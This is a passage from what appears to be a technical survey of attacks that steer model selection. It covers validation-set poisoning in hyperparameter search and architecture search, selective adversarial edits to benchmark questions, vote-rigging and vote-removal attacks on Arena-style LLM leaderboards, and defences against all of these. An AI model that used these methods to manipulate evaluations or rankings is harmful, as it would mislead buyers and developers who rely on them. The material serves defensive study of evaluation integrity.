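In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into $k$ equal parts, called folds. For each hyperparameter setting, the developer trains $k$ models, each on all the folds but one, and scores each model on the fold it didn't train on. With five folds, every example helps to train four models and to test the fifth. If $f(i)$ is the fold that contains example $i$, and $h_c^{(-f)}$ is the model with setting $c$ trained without fold $f$, the score of setting $c$ is

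$$\text{CV}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(h_c^{(-f(i))}, x_i, y_i\bigr).$$

This procedure also puts the poison in the training data. If an attacker alters 100 of 1,000 images, each training set of 800 contains about 80 of them, which gives the training monitors from section 5 a chance to detect the poison. The poison may also become less effective. MOSHI's generator searches for images on which finished candidates have high losses, but a network that has trained on 80 such images may have learned to give the other 20 the labels the attacker wants. A white-box attacker would also have to make the poison before the candidates exist, because they are trained on it.

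Cross-validation also has a drawback for the developer, because the $2\eta$ limit from section 2 no longer holds. An altered example affects a score directly, and it also changes the models trained on it, which changes their losses on clean examples in other folds.

Cross-validation can dilute an attack on a published split. Suppose a public data set has 9,000 training images and 1,000 validation images, and an attacker has changed 11 of the validation labels. If a developer uses the published split, 1.1% of the validation labels are wrong, which is enough to reverse a lead of two points. If the developer instead pools all 10,000 images and uses five-fold cross-validation, the share falls to 0.11%, and the direct effect on the gap between two candidates is at most 0.22 points. However, the wrong labels then enter the training data, and the developer has to train five times as many models.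 For the 180 digit classifiers in the MOSHI grid, that means 900 models.

Poisoned validation samples can also enter training after hold-out selection. Some developers retrain the model with the winning setting on the combined training and validation data, to use every example. MOSHI's samples would then be part of the final model's training data.

### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

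To prevent overfitting, developers often compute the validation loss at regular intervals during training and stop when it no longer falls. Or they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Either way, the validation set influences the weights of the model that enters the comparison.

Random wrong labels can be enough to shift this choice. Suppose a digit classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on every image after five passes through the training data, and 0.99 after twenty, dividing the rest evenly among the other nine digits in both cases. On correctly labelled images, the later checkpoint has the lower log loss, 0.01 against 0.11. On a wrong label, its loss is 6.80 and the earlier checkpoint's is 4.50. With 40 random wrong labels in 1,000, the earlier checkpoint has the lower average loss and is selected. The attacker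 needs to know only that the network grows more confident as it trains. Both checkpoints classify every image correctly in this simplified example, but in a real run the earlier one might also make more mistakes.

Early stopping could also help an attacker who wants a slow model. If the poison caused training to stop too soon for the fast candidates, the slow candidate might actually be the most accurate. Scoring the finished models on clean data would then confirm the wrong choice. Neither MOSHI paper tests this.

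Zhang, Wu and Du (2026) show in *NADS* that if every checkpoint's validation loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its true loss on new data, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss has a true loss at most $2\varepsilon$ above the best one's. The reasoning is the same as for the $2\eta$ limit. This guarantee offers little protection if the developer selects on log loss, because a single altered example can make $\varepsilon$ very large. When validation data is noisy or scarce, Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting overfitting without a validation set, for example from patterns in the weight matrices.

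They also measured the effect of wrong validation answers by replacing 20% or 40% of them with answers to other problems. They fine-tuned LLaMA3.2-3B, a small language model, on programming problems and used 1,000 held-out examples to choose a checkpoint. This intermediate checkpoint helps them pick synthetic examples to train a second model, so that the second model learns programming without losing its older abilities.

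| Validation answers replaced | Second model: programming | Second model: general ability | Synthetic examples in common with the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.39 | 42.52 | 100% |
| 20% | 44.11 | 41.72 | 72% |
| 40% | 43.29 | 40.94 | 58% |

Even with 40% of the answers wrong, the second model lost only 1.1 points in programming and 1.6 in general ability. These scores are indirect evidence about checkpoint selection because they come from a model trained later. The 58% overlap in synthetic examples, shown in the table's last column, is more direct evidence. In a separate comparison of an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, the middle one's synthetic examples overlapped 56% with the early one's and 61% with the late one's. This suggests that heavy random noise moved the choice by roughly one stage of training. An attacker who chose the wrong answers deliberately could probably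 move it as far with fewer of them.

An attacker gains more from changing which checkpoint is selected when the checkpoints differ more. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 completed fine-tuning runs of language models, with 1,038 checkpoints in total. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst, so an attacker who could pick any checkpoint could do noticeable harm.

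But even without an attacker, selection by validation loss was on average 0.76 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 1.32. Selecting on the accuracy of the model's generated answers was about as good as keeping the last checkpoint. Apparent gains were mostly luck. When Chang and colleagues chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other.

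In these runs, a developer could have ignored the validation set when choosing a checkpoint and lost almost nothing on average. An attacker would have had no influence on that choice. The runs were short, at most 756 training steps, and mostly on mathematics. In a longer run that overfits, the last checkpoint could be a much worse choice.

Chang and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The rule needs no labels, so an attacker who changes only labels can't affect it. It did 0.90 points better than selecting by validation loss, though not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

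### Successive halving

Successive halving reduces computing time by dropping weak candidates early instead of training every candidate to the end. A developer with 32 candidates might train each briefly, score them, drop the worse half and continue with the other 16. After five rounds, one candidate is left.

Early scores are very important because a candidate that drops out doesn't return. An attacker can remove the best candidate by pushing it into the lower half just once, even if all later scores are clean. The developer then has no fully trained version of it to compare with the eventual winner.

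Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, studied this weakness in a more abstract setting. A learner divides $T$ tests among $L$ candidates, and each test returns a noisy score between 0 and 1. An attacker can alter these scores by a total of at most $C$ over the whole search. This attacker is more powerful than one who edits validation examples. It can lower one candidate's score without changing the others, whereas an altered example affects every candidate scored on it.

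Their attack on successive halving needs only the first round. Suppose the best candidate leads all the others by $\Delta$. The attacker lowers its average score by $2\Delta$, so that it appears to trail them by $\Delta$, and the learner drops it. This is cheap because the first round spreads its tests over all the candidates, and the best one gets only $T/(L \log_2 L)$ of them. With 32 candidates, that is one test in 160. The total alteration only has to be slightly more than

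$$\frac{2\Delta T}{L \log_2 L},$$

and if the search is long enough, successive halving then misses the best candidate at least half the time.

Zhong and colleagues' alternative also eliminates half of the remaining candidates in each round, but it picks one of them at random for each test instead of following a fixed schedule. The attacker has to alter the scores before knowing which candidate the learner will test, so most alterations to the best candidate's score have no effect because the learner tests a different candidate.

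In one simulation with 32 candidates and 2,000 tests, the best candidate succeeded in 40% of tests and the runner-up in 33%. The attacker could change only two successes into failures. Successive halving found the best candidate in 42 of 100 trials, and the randomised method found it in 76. Across six such settings, the success rates were 40% to 64% for successive halving and 60% to 91% for the randomised method. A third method, which tests all the candidates equally often on a fixed schedule, had success rates of 7% to 19%. All these figures come from searches under attack, so they don't show how many of the failures the attack caused. The gap between successive halving and the randomised method was wider in longer searches with more corruption. With 32 candidates and an average alteration of 0.008 per test, the randomised method's success rate approached 100%, while that of successive halving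 seemed to fall towards zero.

The randomised method has a proven safe level. As the number of tests grows, its chance of finding the best candidate approaches 1 if

$$\frac{C}{T} < \frac{\Delta}{8 \lceil \log_2 L \rceil},$$

where $\Delta$ is the best candidate's lead over the runner-up. If $C/T$ is greater than $2\Delta$, no method is reliable, because for any method there is a case in which it fails about half the time. The argument resembles the one about ties in section 2. The attacker can make two situations with different best candidates produce the same scores. For 32 candidates and a lead of 0.02, the safe level is 0.0005 per test and the hopeless level is 0.04. The real boundary could be anywhere in that 80-fold range.

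*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the attacker to a fixed probability of replacing each score. Even with unlimited tests, the learner can then know a candidate's true average only to within some uncertainty $U$, which depends on that probability and on how much the scores vary. The learner can identify the best candidate only if its true average is more than $2U$ above the runner-up's.

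Mukherjee and colleagues estimate averages with trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest scores. Trimming would help a developer who selects on log loss and faces a few enormous losses, such as those from the four added images in section 2. It helps much less with accuracy, where every score is 0 or 1 and a tampered score looks like any other.

Testing candidates in random order gives little protection against a poisoned validation set, because the poisoned examples are in place before the search starts and affect every candidate regardless of order. Randomly sampling the examples can help. Suppose the developer saves time by using the same 100 of 1,000 validation images in every first round. If classifier A leads B by two points, that lead is only two images, and an attacker who knows which images the developer uses can put B ahead by changing two labels. If the developer draws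 a new random 100 each time, each sample has an 81% chance of containing neither relabeled image.

### Bayesian optimisation

Instead of trying every combination on a grid, Bayesian optimisation tries one setting at a time and uses the scores so far to choose the next. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score $\mu(x)$ of each untried setting $x$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. A common rule, GP-UCB, next tries the setting with the highest value of

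$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ controls how much uncertainty counts. The rule favours settings that look good and settings about which little is known.

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2022) presents attacks that push such a search towards a region the attacker chooses. In a search for a digit classifier, the region might be all networks with at least eight layers. The attacker leaves scores inside the region alone and lowers scores outside it so that the best setting appears to be inside. One version, clipping, caps the outside scores just below the best inside score, so the attacker has to know the true scores. Another, aggressive subtraction, takes the same amount off every outside score and doesn't require that knowledge. As in the work on successive halving, the attacker alters the scores directly.

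Such an attack can require little total alteration because the attacker has nothing left to alter once the search stays inside the region. If each alteration is at most $B_0$, and an undisturbed search makes at most $N_0$ clearly inferior choices, the total alteration is at most $B_0 N_0$ when the altered scores meet certain smoothness conditions. A search that quickly stops trying poor settings has a small $N_0$, so misleading it takes less alteration.

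Han and Scarlett tested the attacks mainly on artificial functions with up to six variables and on a simulated robot that pushes an object. For most of these problems, some version of the attack worked by changing scores by a total of no more than about the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. For a digit classifier whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 98% depending on its settings, that would be a total of 48 percentage points over the whole search. The attacks were harder when scores kept rising beyond the edge of the target region. Han and Scarlett expect search methods that permanently rule out poor-looking settings to be easier to attack, because the attacker can make them discard the true optimum.

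An attacker who can only edit validation examples has less control than one who can edit scores directly. If the developer selects on accuracy and the attacker replaces 1% of the examples, no score moves by more than one percentage point, so the attacker can't take ten points off every shallow network. The attacker also has to prepare the examples before knowing which settings the search will try. But the same poisoned examples affect every score without further tampering. Over 100 trials, shifts of up to one point each could add up to 100 points, although the attacker can't concentrate them on the few scores that matter most.

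The harm could also exceed the $2\eta$ limit, because that limit compares the chosen model only with other models the developer has trained. If tampered early scores steer the search away from a good region of settings, the developer never trains a model with the best settings in that region. Rescoring the existing candidates on clean data wouldn't reveal what the search missed.

### Architecture search

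The closest experiment to validation-set poisoning in an automated search is the attack from section 1, in which Coalson and colleagues targeted DARTS, a 2019 neural architecture search method that chooses among about $10^{18}$ network designs. DARTS builds one large network instead of training each design separately. This network contains all the possible operations, such as convolutions, pooling and skip connections (which pass their input on unchanged), and gives each an adjustable weight. During the search, DARTS adjusts these operation weights together with the network's ordinary parameters, then keeps the operations with the highest weights. The developer trains the resulting design from scratch.

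To find out how much harm was possible, Coalson and colleagues first ran DARTS in reverse to find bad designs. These averaged 93.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.20% for designs from the normal search. They then poisoned up to 10% of the images before the search began and retrained each chosen design on clean data.

| Data used for the search | Share altered | Accuracy after clean retraining |
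|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0% | 97.20% |
| Images with slight random noise | 10% | 97.06% |
| Crafted poison, tuned on one network | 10% | 97.12% |
| Crafted poison, tuned on six networks | 10% | 97.18% |
| Random wrong labels | 5% | 96.20% |
| Random wrong labels | 10% | 96.37% |
| No search, designs picked at random | – | 96.88% |

The crafted poison did no better than noise, and searching on wrong labels produced worse designs than picking one at random. But the differences are small. Each figure is an average of five runs, and with wrong labels the runs varied by about half a point. Searching also had little room to improve results, since random designs came within 0.32 points of the clean search.

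The comparison isn't quite fair because the crafted images had to keep their correct labels and look unchanged to a person, a restriction that doesn't apply to the random labels or MOSHI's samples. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the crafted images were tuned too closely to particular networks, and that the clean images, which were far more numerous, counteracted their effect on the search.

The worst design that wrong labels produced had one convolution and used skip connections everywhere else. Convolutions account for most of the computation in such networks, so this design was probably faster than a normal one. An attacker who wanted a model that was slow or used a lot of power would need a different kind of poisoning.

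Two papers that predate the DARTS work, one by Zhong and colleagues and the other by Han and Scarlett, also narrow MOSHI's claim to be first. They showed that corrupted scores can mislead a search among candidates. However, none of the three papers poisoned validation data alone. The DARTS experiments poisoned the data for the whole search, which could also affect the large network's ordinary parameters, and the other two papers altered scores without changing any examples.

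## Tampering with the data used to rank language models

Many organisations choose among finished language models instead of training their own. They often use scores on a public benchmark or a ranking built from people's votes. Because the models are fixed, the benchmark questions or votes determine which one looks best, just as the validation set does in hold-out selection.

The best-known vote-based ranking is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement among the decisions that such rankings inform.

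### From paired votes to a ranking

A benchmark works like a validation set scored on accuracy. MMLU, for example, has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Every model answers the same questions, and the one with the most right answers ranks first, so the arithmetic from section 2 applies unchanged.

Votes need more processing. On Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet weaker opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assuming that

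$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The ranking software computes the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then sorts the models by strength. Only differences in strength affect the win probabilities, so one model's strength can be fixed at zero.

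Suppose three models have met in 300 votes:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 52 | 48 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 63 | 37 |

With C's strength fixed at zero, the best-fitting strengths are 0.475 for A and 0.462 for B, so A ranks first. Because every pair has the same number of votes, the ranking follows total wins, with 112 for A, 111 for B and 77 for C.

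Suppose an attacker changes two of C's wins over B into wins for B. B then ranks first with 113 wins, although A still beats B by 52 to 48 and no vote involving A has changed. Changing one of A's wins over B into a win for B would have twice the effect on the gap between them, so a single change would put B ahead by 112 to 111.

The differences between the top models on Arena are about this small. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. If that gap were spread evenly over the 19 places, each model would beat the one ranked just below it about 50.4% of the time.

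### Editing benchmark questions

An attacker who can edit a benchmark might want to lower one model's score without affecting its rivals. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, using 285 MMLU questions and three small open models: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each run targeted one of the three.

The attack software makes small edits to a question or its instructions, but not to the answer options, until the victim model answers incorrectly or no edits remain to try. Automatic checks are meant to preserve the meaning. The search uses the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, so the attacker needs access to these internal outputs. One method, BAE, replaces words with ones suggested by the language model BERT, and another, DeepWordBug, introduces typos.

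The group ran both methods unmodified, then added a selectivity check, which MOSHI's generator lacks. The check accepts an edit only if the victim model answers wrongly and both other models answer correctly.

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. A dash means the group had results only for chemistry questions, which aren't comparable with the rest.

| Victim | Edits | Victim, no check | Other two, no check | Victim, with check | Other two, with check |
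|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Words | −12 | −6, −5 | −13 | 0, +2 |
| Mistral-7B | Typos | −12 | −2, −4 | −12 | +1, 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Words | −22 | −8, −9 | −27 | −8, – |
| Qwen2-7B | Typos | −15 | −4, −5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words | −16 | −6, −5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Typos | −8 | −1, 0 | −6 | 0, +1 |

With the check, the attacks on Mistral hardly affected the other two models. Without the check, the average gap between the victim and the others ranged from 6.5 to 13.5 points across the six attacks, according to Dubrovsky and colleagues' figures, although they write that the gap rarely exceeded five points. Some gap is expected because the search stops as soon as the victim fails.

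Even without the check, the edits could change which model ranked first. Before the attack, Qwen2-7B answered 74% of the questions correctly, Llama 69% and Mistral 59%. After the word edits aimed at Qwen, Llama led with 60%, followed by Qwen with 52% and Mistral with 51%. Qwen's original lead was only about 14 questions, so about 15 edits would have been enough if each had made Qwen lose a correct answer and Llama had lost none.

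The largest reversal was between two models of the same family. With the check, word edits lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 74% to 58%, while the score of the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%.

A second approach doesn't need the victim's internal outputs. A separate language model paraphrased the questions, and the group kept the versions that made Qwen2.5-7B fail while the other models answered as before. Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 81% to 75%, and to 71% after three rounds of training the paraphrasing model on its own best results. The group describes the effect on the other models as two points at most, but Llama's score was down four points in the second round. Raising a score selectively was harder, as the paraphrases that added five points to Qwen2.5-7B's score lowered Llama's by 16.

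Some of the lost points may reflect formatting more than knowledge. Each model could produce only one token, and the group counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong. One of the edits they describe replaced "Answer:" with "note", which might lead a model to begin with something other than a letter. All the models were small, so the experiments don't show how well such edits would work on the much stronger models that most buyers compare today.

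### Adding votes

An attacker can add votes to an open ranking without breaking into anything. The main obstacle is that models are paired at random. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that 126 votes were enough to lift a model from 129th to 128th place on a simulated leaderboard, and 1,246 lifted it 50 places. But these figures count only votes on pairs that seemed to include the promoted model. A given model appears in only about 1% of pairs, so gaining even one place took over 10,000 interactions with the site, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025).

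Min and colleagues found a method that needs fewer votes. Their attacker votes on every pair, because votes on other models also affect the ranking, as in the three-model example. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, adding a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several strategies on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, letting the attacker add up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total. One strategy, which calculates the most helpful vote for each new pair, raised models by up to 20 places and moved eight into the top five.

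In the other voting strategy, the attacker votes for the promoted model if it is in the pair, and otherwise for the worse answer. This raised models by up to 15 places and moved 15 of them into the top five. The attacker needs to recognise only the promoted model.

Gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. Models with many rivals just above them were the easiest to move, while those in second to fourth place were harder, partly because they already had more votes.

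Arena hides the models' names, but an attacker can often work them out. For most of the open models tested, Fleisig and colleagues could compute the probability each model assigned to an answer, and their most confident guesses were right over 80% of the time. For closed models, they compared the answer with a fresh one from the same model and were right about 40% to 50% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

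### Picking prompts that favour one model

An attacker can also vote honestly but influence the rankings by choosing the prompts. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added votes in that language. This raised models by up to 15 places, as when Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. As few as 500 added prompts affected the rankings. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics raised models by up to 14 places, and would be harder to detect than a large number of prompts in Hungarian.

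These gains may be too high, because the group copied existing votes instead of collecting new ones. They accepted any language with at least 20 votes. If a model did well in 20 votes partly by luck, adding 10,000 votes would copy each result 500 times, including the lucky ones. New prompts in the same language would probably give a less favourable result. In the group's regression, models gained more when their best language had fewer votes, which fits this explanation but would also fit if models really differ more in rare languages.

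The number of added votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, in tests from a quarter to twice the original size. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes. If the proportion holds there, an attacker would need to add about 100,000 votes (2%), which is a lot to get past bot detection. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the data set in the experiments. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on a live ranking.

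### Adding models, and the defences tested

Model providers can also raise a model's rank by submitting more models. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the promoted model most, typically one that the promoted model beat but its rivals didn't. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. When they combined this method with chosen prompts, the largest gain was 45 places.

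Hays and colleagues studied a simpler version, in which a provider submits the same model several times. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the provider another chance to rank high by luck. Under their proposed rule, providers must also rank their own models. Where the votes produce a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. The most a provider can gain from copies then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair of models.

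Fleisig and colleagues tested one defence, which gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. At the best setting, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, while the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They didn't test the weighting against added votes or chosen prompts, for which they propose measures such as requiring voters to log in, flagging people whose votes always help the same model, and giving equal weight to different groups of prompts.

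### Removing votes to test a ranking

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that someone would have to remove only two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003%, to change the top model. The top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, then swapped places.

Trying every combination would take too long, since there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes. The method instead estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. Removing vote $n$ changes the fitted strengths by approximately

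$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx -H^{-1} x_n (y_n - p_n).$$

Here $x_n$ marks the two models being compared, with 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the first model's probability of winning under the fitted strengths. The matrix $H$ reflects how precisely all the votes determine the strengths. The difference $y_n - p_n$ is large in magnitude when the result is an upset, so a strong model's loss to a weak one counts for more than an expected win.

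In the three-model example, A leads B by 0.0136. Each of A's wins over B adds about 0.0135 to that lead, and each of C's wins over B adds about 0.0083, so the method would remove A's wins over B first. Removing one produces a tie, and removing two puts B ahead.

The method sorts the votes by influence, removes the most influential ones, and fits the model again. The refit is exact, so any change in ranking it shows is real. The method can still miss small groups of votes that matter only in combination. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for a data set of about 50,000 votes.

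Two votes decided the top place on Chatbot Arena, and in both, one of the GPT-4 models lost to a much weaker model. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times.

MT-bench was much sturdier. The top model in its human ranking changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models. Any ranking is fragile when the race is close. When the group took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the winner required removing 38 votes instead of two. Historical basketball results were fragile too, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

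These figures measure worst-case sensitivity. Huang and colleagues didn't observe an attack, and their method doesn't assume that anyone is acting in bad faith. Removing data at random has far less effect. Removing a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. In the other rankings tested, the top model never changed.

Arena also publishes rankings that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. In these rankings, removing 29 votes, only 0.05% of the total, changed the group of models in first place.

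Outsiders can't normally delete votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares removing votes with reversing and adding them. On the same 57,477 votes, its method changed the top model with five removals, three reversals or nine additions. Five is not the minimum, since Huang and colleagues needed only two removals. On MT-bench, the method took 92 removals or 46 reversals, and adding votes did not change the top model within a limit of 5% of the data.

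The nine added votes didn't have to be dishonest. If the attacker could choose which models were compared, the ranking changed even when every added vote went to the model that was already ahead. Arena's users can't choose the pairs in anonymous votes, which is one reason the attackers simulated by Fleisig and colleagues needed so many more votes.

### What the attacker must control

| Tampering | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Size of the change in the experiments |
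|---|---|---|---|
| Editing benchmark questions | Write access to the questions or instructions | How the victim and its rivals answer each version | 6 to 27 points off the victim's score |
| Adding votes | Ordinary use of the site, without being blocked | Which models wrote the answers | Two or three places for under 2,000 votes in about 100,000 |
| Adding chosen prompts | The same | Where the promoted model does well | Some movement from 500 prompts |
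| Removing votes | Control of the stored votes | The full voting record | A new top model after two removals in 57,477 |

Editing benchmark questions is most similar to MOSHI, because the attacker needs access to a file and has to tailor the changes to particular models. Adding votes takes the least access and is the most plausible route for a provider that wants to promote its own model. Removing votes takes the fewest changes but the most access, and someone who controlled the stored votes could instead reverse them or publish a false ranking.

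### Where the parallel with a validation set ends

Tampering is probably easier to detect in a public ranking than in a developer's validation set, which is usually private and may never be used by anyone else. Many people watch public rankings, including rival providers with a strong interest in spotting manipulation, and an altered copy of a public benchmark would give scores that don't match other people's published scores. But an attacker who succeeds with a public ranking can influence many buyers at once.

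Developers also cannot check a suspicious vote against a correct answer, as they can check an image's label by looking at the image again. A vote records an opinion, and an unusual one may be sincere. An attacker who picks the prompts can make the ranking misleading even when every vote is honest.

Buyers usually look at more than one number. Hays and colleagues describe users who compare only models below a certain price or response time, or only those with open weights. A buyer who checks price and speed would notice that a model is slow and expensive, which is the kind of harm MOSHI's latency attack is meant to hide. If two models at the top are nearly equal, swapping them does the buyer little harm, and the main victim may be the provider that loses first place.

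The parallel with validation-set poisoning is much closer when a company ranks models with its own test questions or its employees' votes. Such a ranking has few votes, few people monitor it, and the company may buy a model based on it alone. Manipulation of a public arena can also affect companies that take their test prompts from it. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if an attacker has flooded the arena with prompts that suit one model, later tests built from those prompts will favour similar models too.

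## How to make model selection harder to steer

Nobody has published a test of any safeguard against MOSHI. Petrucci and colleagues suggested one countermeasure but didn't test it, and Pajola and colleagues didn't discuss defences. Some experiments have tested robust scores and input filters, but only against accidental errors or a different attack. The case for the other measures rests on arithmetic and ordinary security practice.

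### Control who can change the data

An attacker who can't write to the validation set can't poison it, so the first step is to restrict write access and log every change. The closest official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend that whoever revises a data set sign the revision, and that a signed ledger accept only new entries so that nobody can change data without leaving a trace. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

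The agencies ask for digital signatures on data used in training and other "processes that affect model parameters". In hold-out selection, validation data doesn't affect any parameters, so a team that followed this advice literally could leave the validation file unsigned. The agencies probably didn't intend this gap, since they also call for protecting all data sets used in development. A simple fix is to sign the validation file too and check its signature every time a script scores the candidates.

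A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one label produces a completely different code. The developer can record the validation file's hash when the data arrives and check it before each selection, which takes almost no time. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so the check won't detect poison that was already in the public file. A hash stored in the same repository as the file adds little protection, because an attacker with write access can replace both. If the curator signs the file, the attacker would also need the curator's private key to forge the signature.

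For data sets that are lists of web addresses, the NSA recommends including a hash for each item and tells downloaders to discard items that fail the check. This stops an attacker from swapping in new images, but discarding images also changes the set. Suppose the attacker controls 21 of the images that only classifier A from section 2 gets right, and makes them all fail the check. A's score falls from 920 to 899, so the developer selects B, which still scores 900. This attack requires nearly twice as many images as changing labels, but a developer should still investigate an unusual number of failed checks.

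If the validation set was poisoned before it was hashed, the developer needs data from another source. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) assumes that a defender has a small trusted validation set, partly because it is feasible to verify a few sources. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) uses such a set to choose hyperparameters that limit the damage from poisoned training data. Neither paper tests an attack on the validation set, but the point about verifying a few sources still applies.

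A small trusted set gives noisy comparisons. On 200 trusted images, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 2.0 points, as large as A's lead, so B would come out ahead about one time in six. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, give the general rule that the noise has to be small compared with the gap between the candidates, and that it shrinks only with the square root of the number of validation examples. A small trusted set is therefore better for rejecting bad candidates than for ranking good ones. For example, fifty images are plenty to identify a classifier that gets one digit in ten right.

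### Draw a new split

Suppose a public data set has 9,000 clean training examples and 1,000 validation examples, 100 of which an attacker has poisoned. The developer pools all 10,000 examples and draws a new random split of the same sizes. The new validation set will contain 10 poisoned examples on average, and usually between 4 and 16. Its average poisoning rate is therefore about 1% instead of 10%, which lowers the 2η limit from 20 points to about 2.

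As with cross-validation, the other 90 or so end up in the training data, and the developer has to train every candidate again. The developer could also defend the training run, but Abad and colleagues found that many backdoor defences noticeably lower a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues take a different approach and replace the average gradient in each training step with an estimate that outliers can't easily move. Their guarantees cover models such as linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks like those in the MOSHI grids.

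If only the validation file is suspect, a better option than pooling is to discard it and hold out 1,000 of the 9,000 training examples instead. If the attacker changed only the validation file, as in MOSHI, both new sets are clean. The developer has to retrain, with 11% less training data. Pooling makes more sense when both files are equally suspect. It is a mistake when the validation set is the trusted one, because, as *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* notes, it would put poison "across all splits".

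The new split must also be unpredictable. Developers often fix the random seed at a familiar value such as 42 so that others can reproduce their results. An attacker who knows the seed and the order of the examples can work out which 100 or so old validation examples will be in the new validation set, and poison only those. The new validation set is then 10% poisoned again and the training set is clean, so the re-split has achieved nothing. Developers can prevent this by choosing the seed at random after the data arrives, then recording it so that their results remain reproducible.

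### Use scores that a few examples can't move

Capping the log loss on each image at 2.30 raised the number of images the attacker needed in section 2 from 4 to 32. A cap could also have blocked the most damaging MOSHI result at low poisoning rates. Suppose, as section 4 conjectured, that the promoted digit classifier had a loss of 2.303 on every image and the rightful winner had a clean loss of 0.108. With 10% poison and a cap of 2.303, the rightful winner's average can't exceed

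$$0.9 \times 0.108 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.33,$$

so the poor classifier can't win, whatever the poisoned images look like. Without a cap, the attacker could still have succeeded with extreme enough images. The cap gives no such assurance when the attacker replaces the whole set, and it has the drawback already described of hiding how serious a model's confident mistakes are.

Median-of-means selection limits the influence of a few examples in another way. Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, propose it as a robust alternative to cross-validation. For each pair of candidates $c$ and $d$, the developer divides the validation examples into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_V$, averages the difference in loss within each block, and takes the median:

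$$T(c,d) = \operatorname*{median}_{v=1,\dots,V}\; \frac{1}{|B_v|}\sum_{i \in B_v}\bigl(\ell(h_c,x_i,y_i)-\ell(h_d,x_i,y_i)\bigr).$$

The selected candidate is the one whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, $\arg\min_c \max_d T(c,d)$. With only two candidates, this is the one with the lower loss in the median block.

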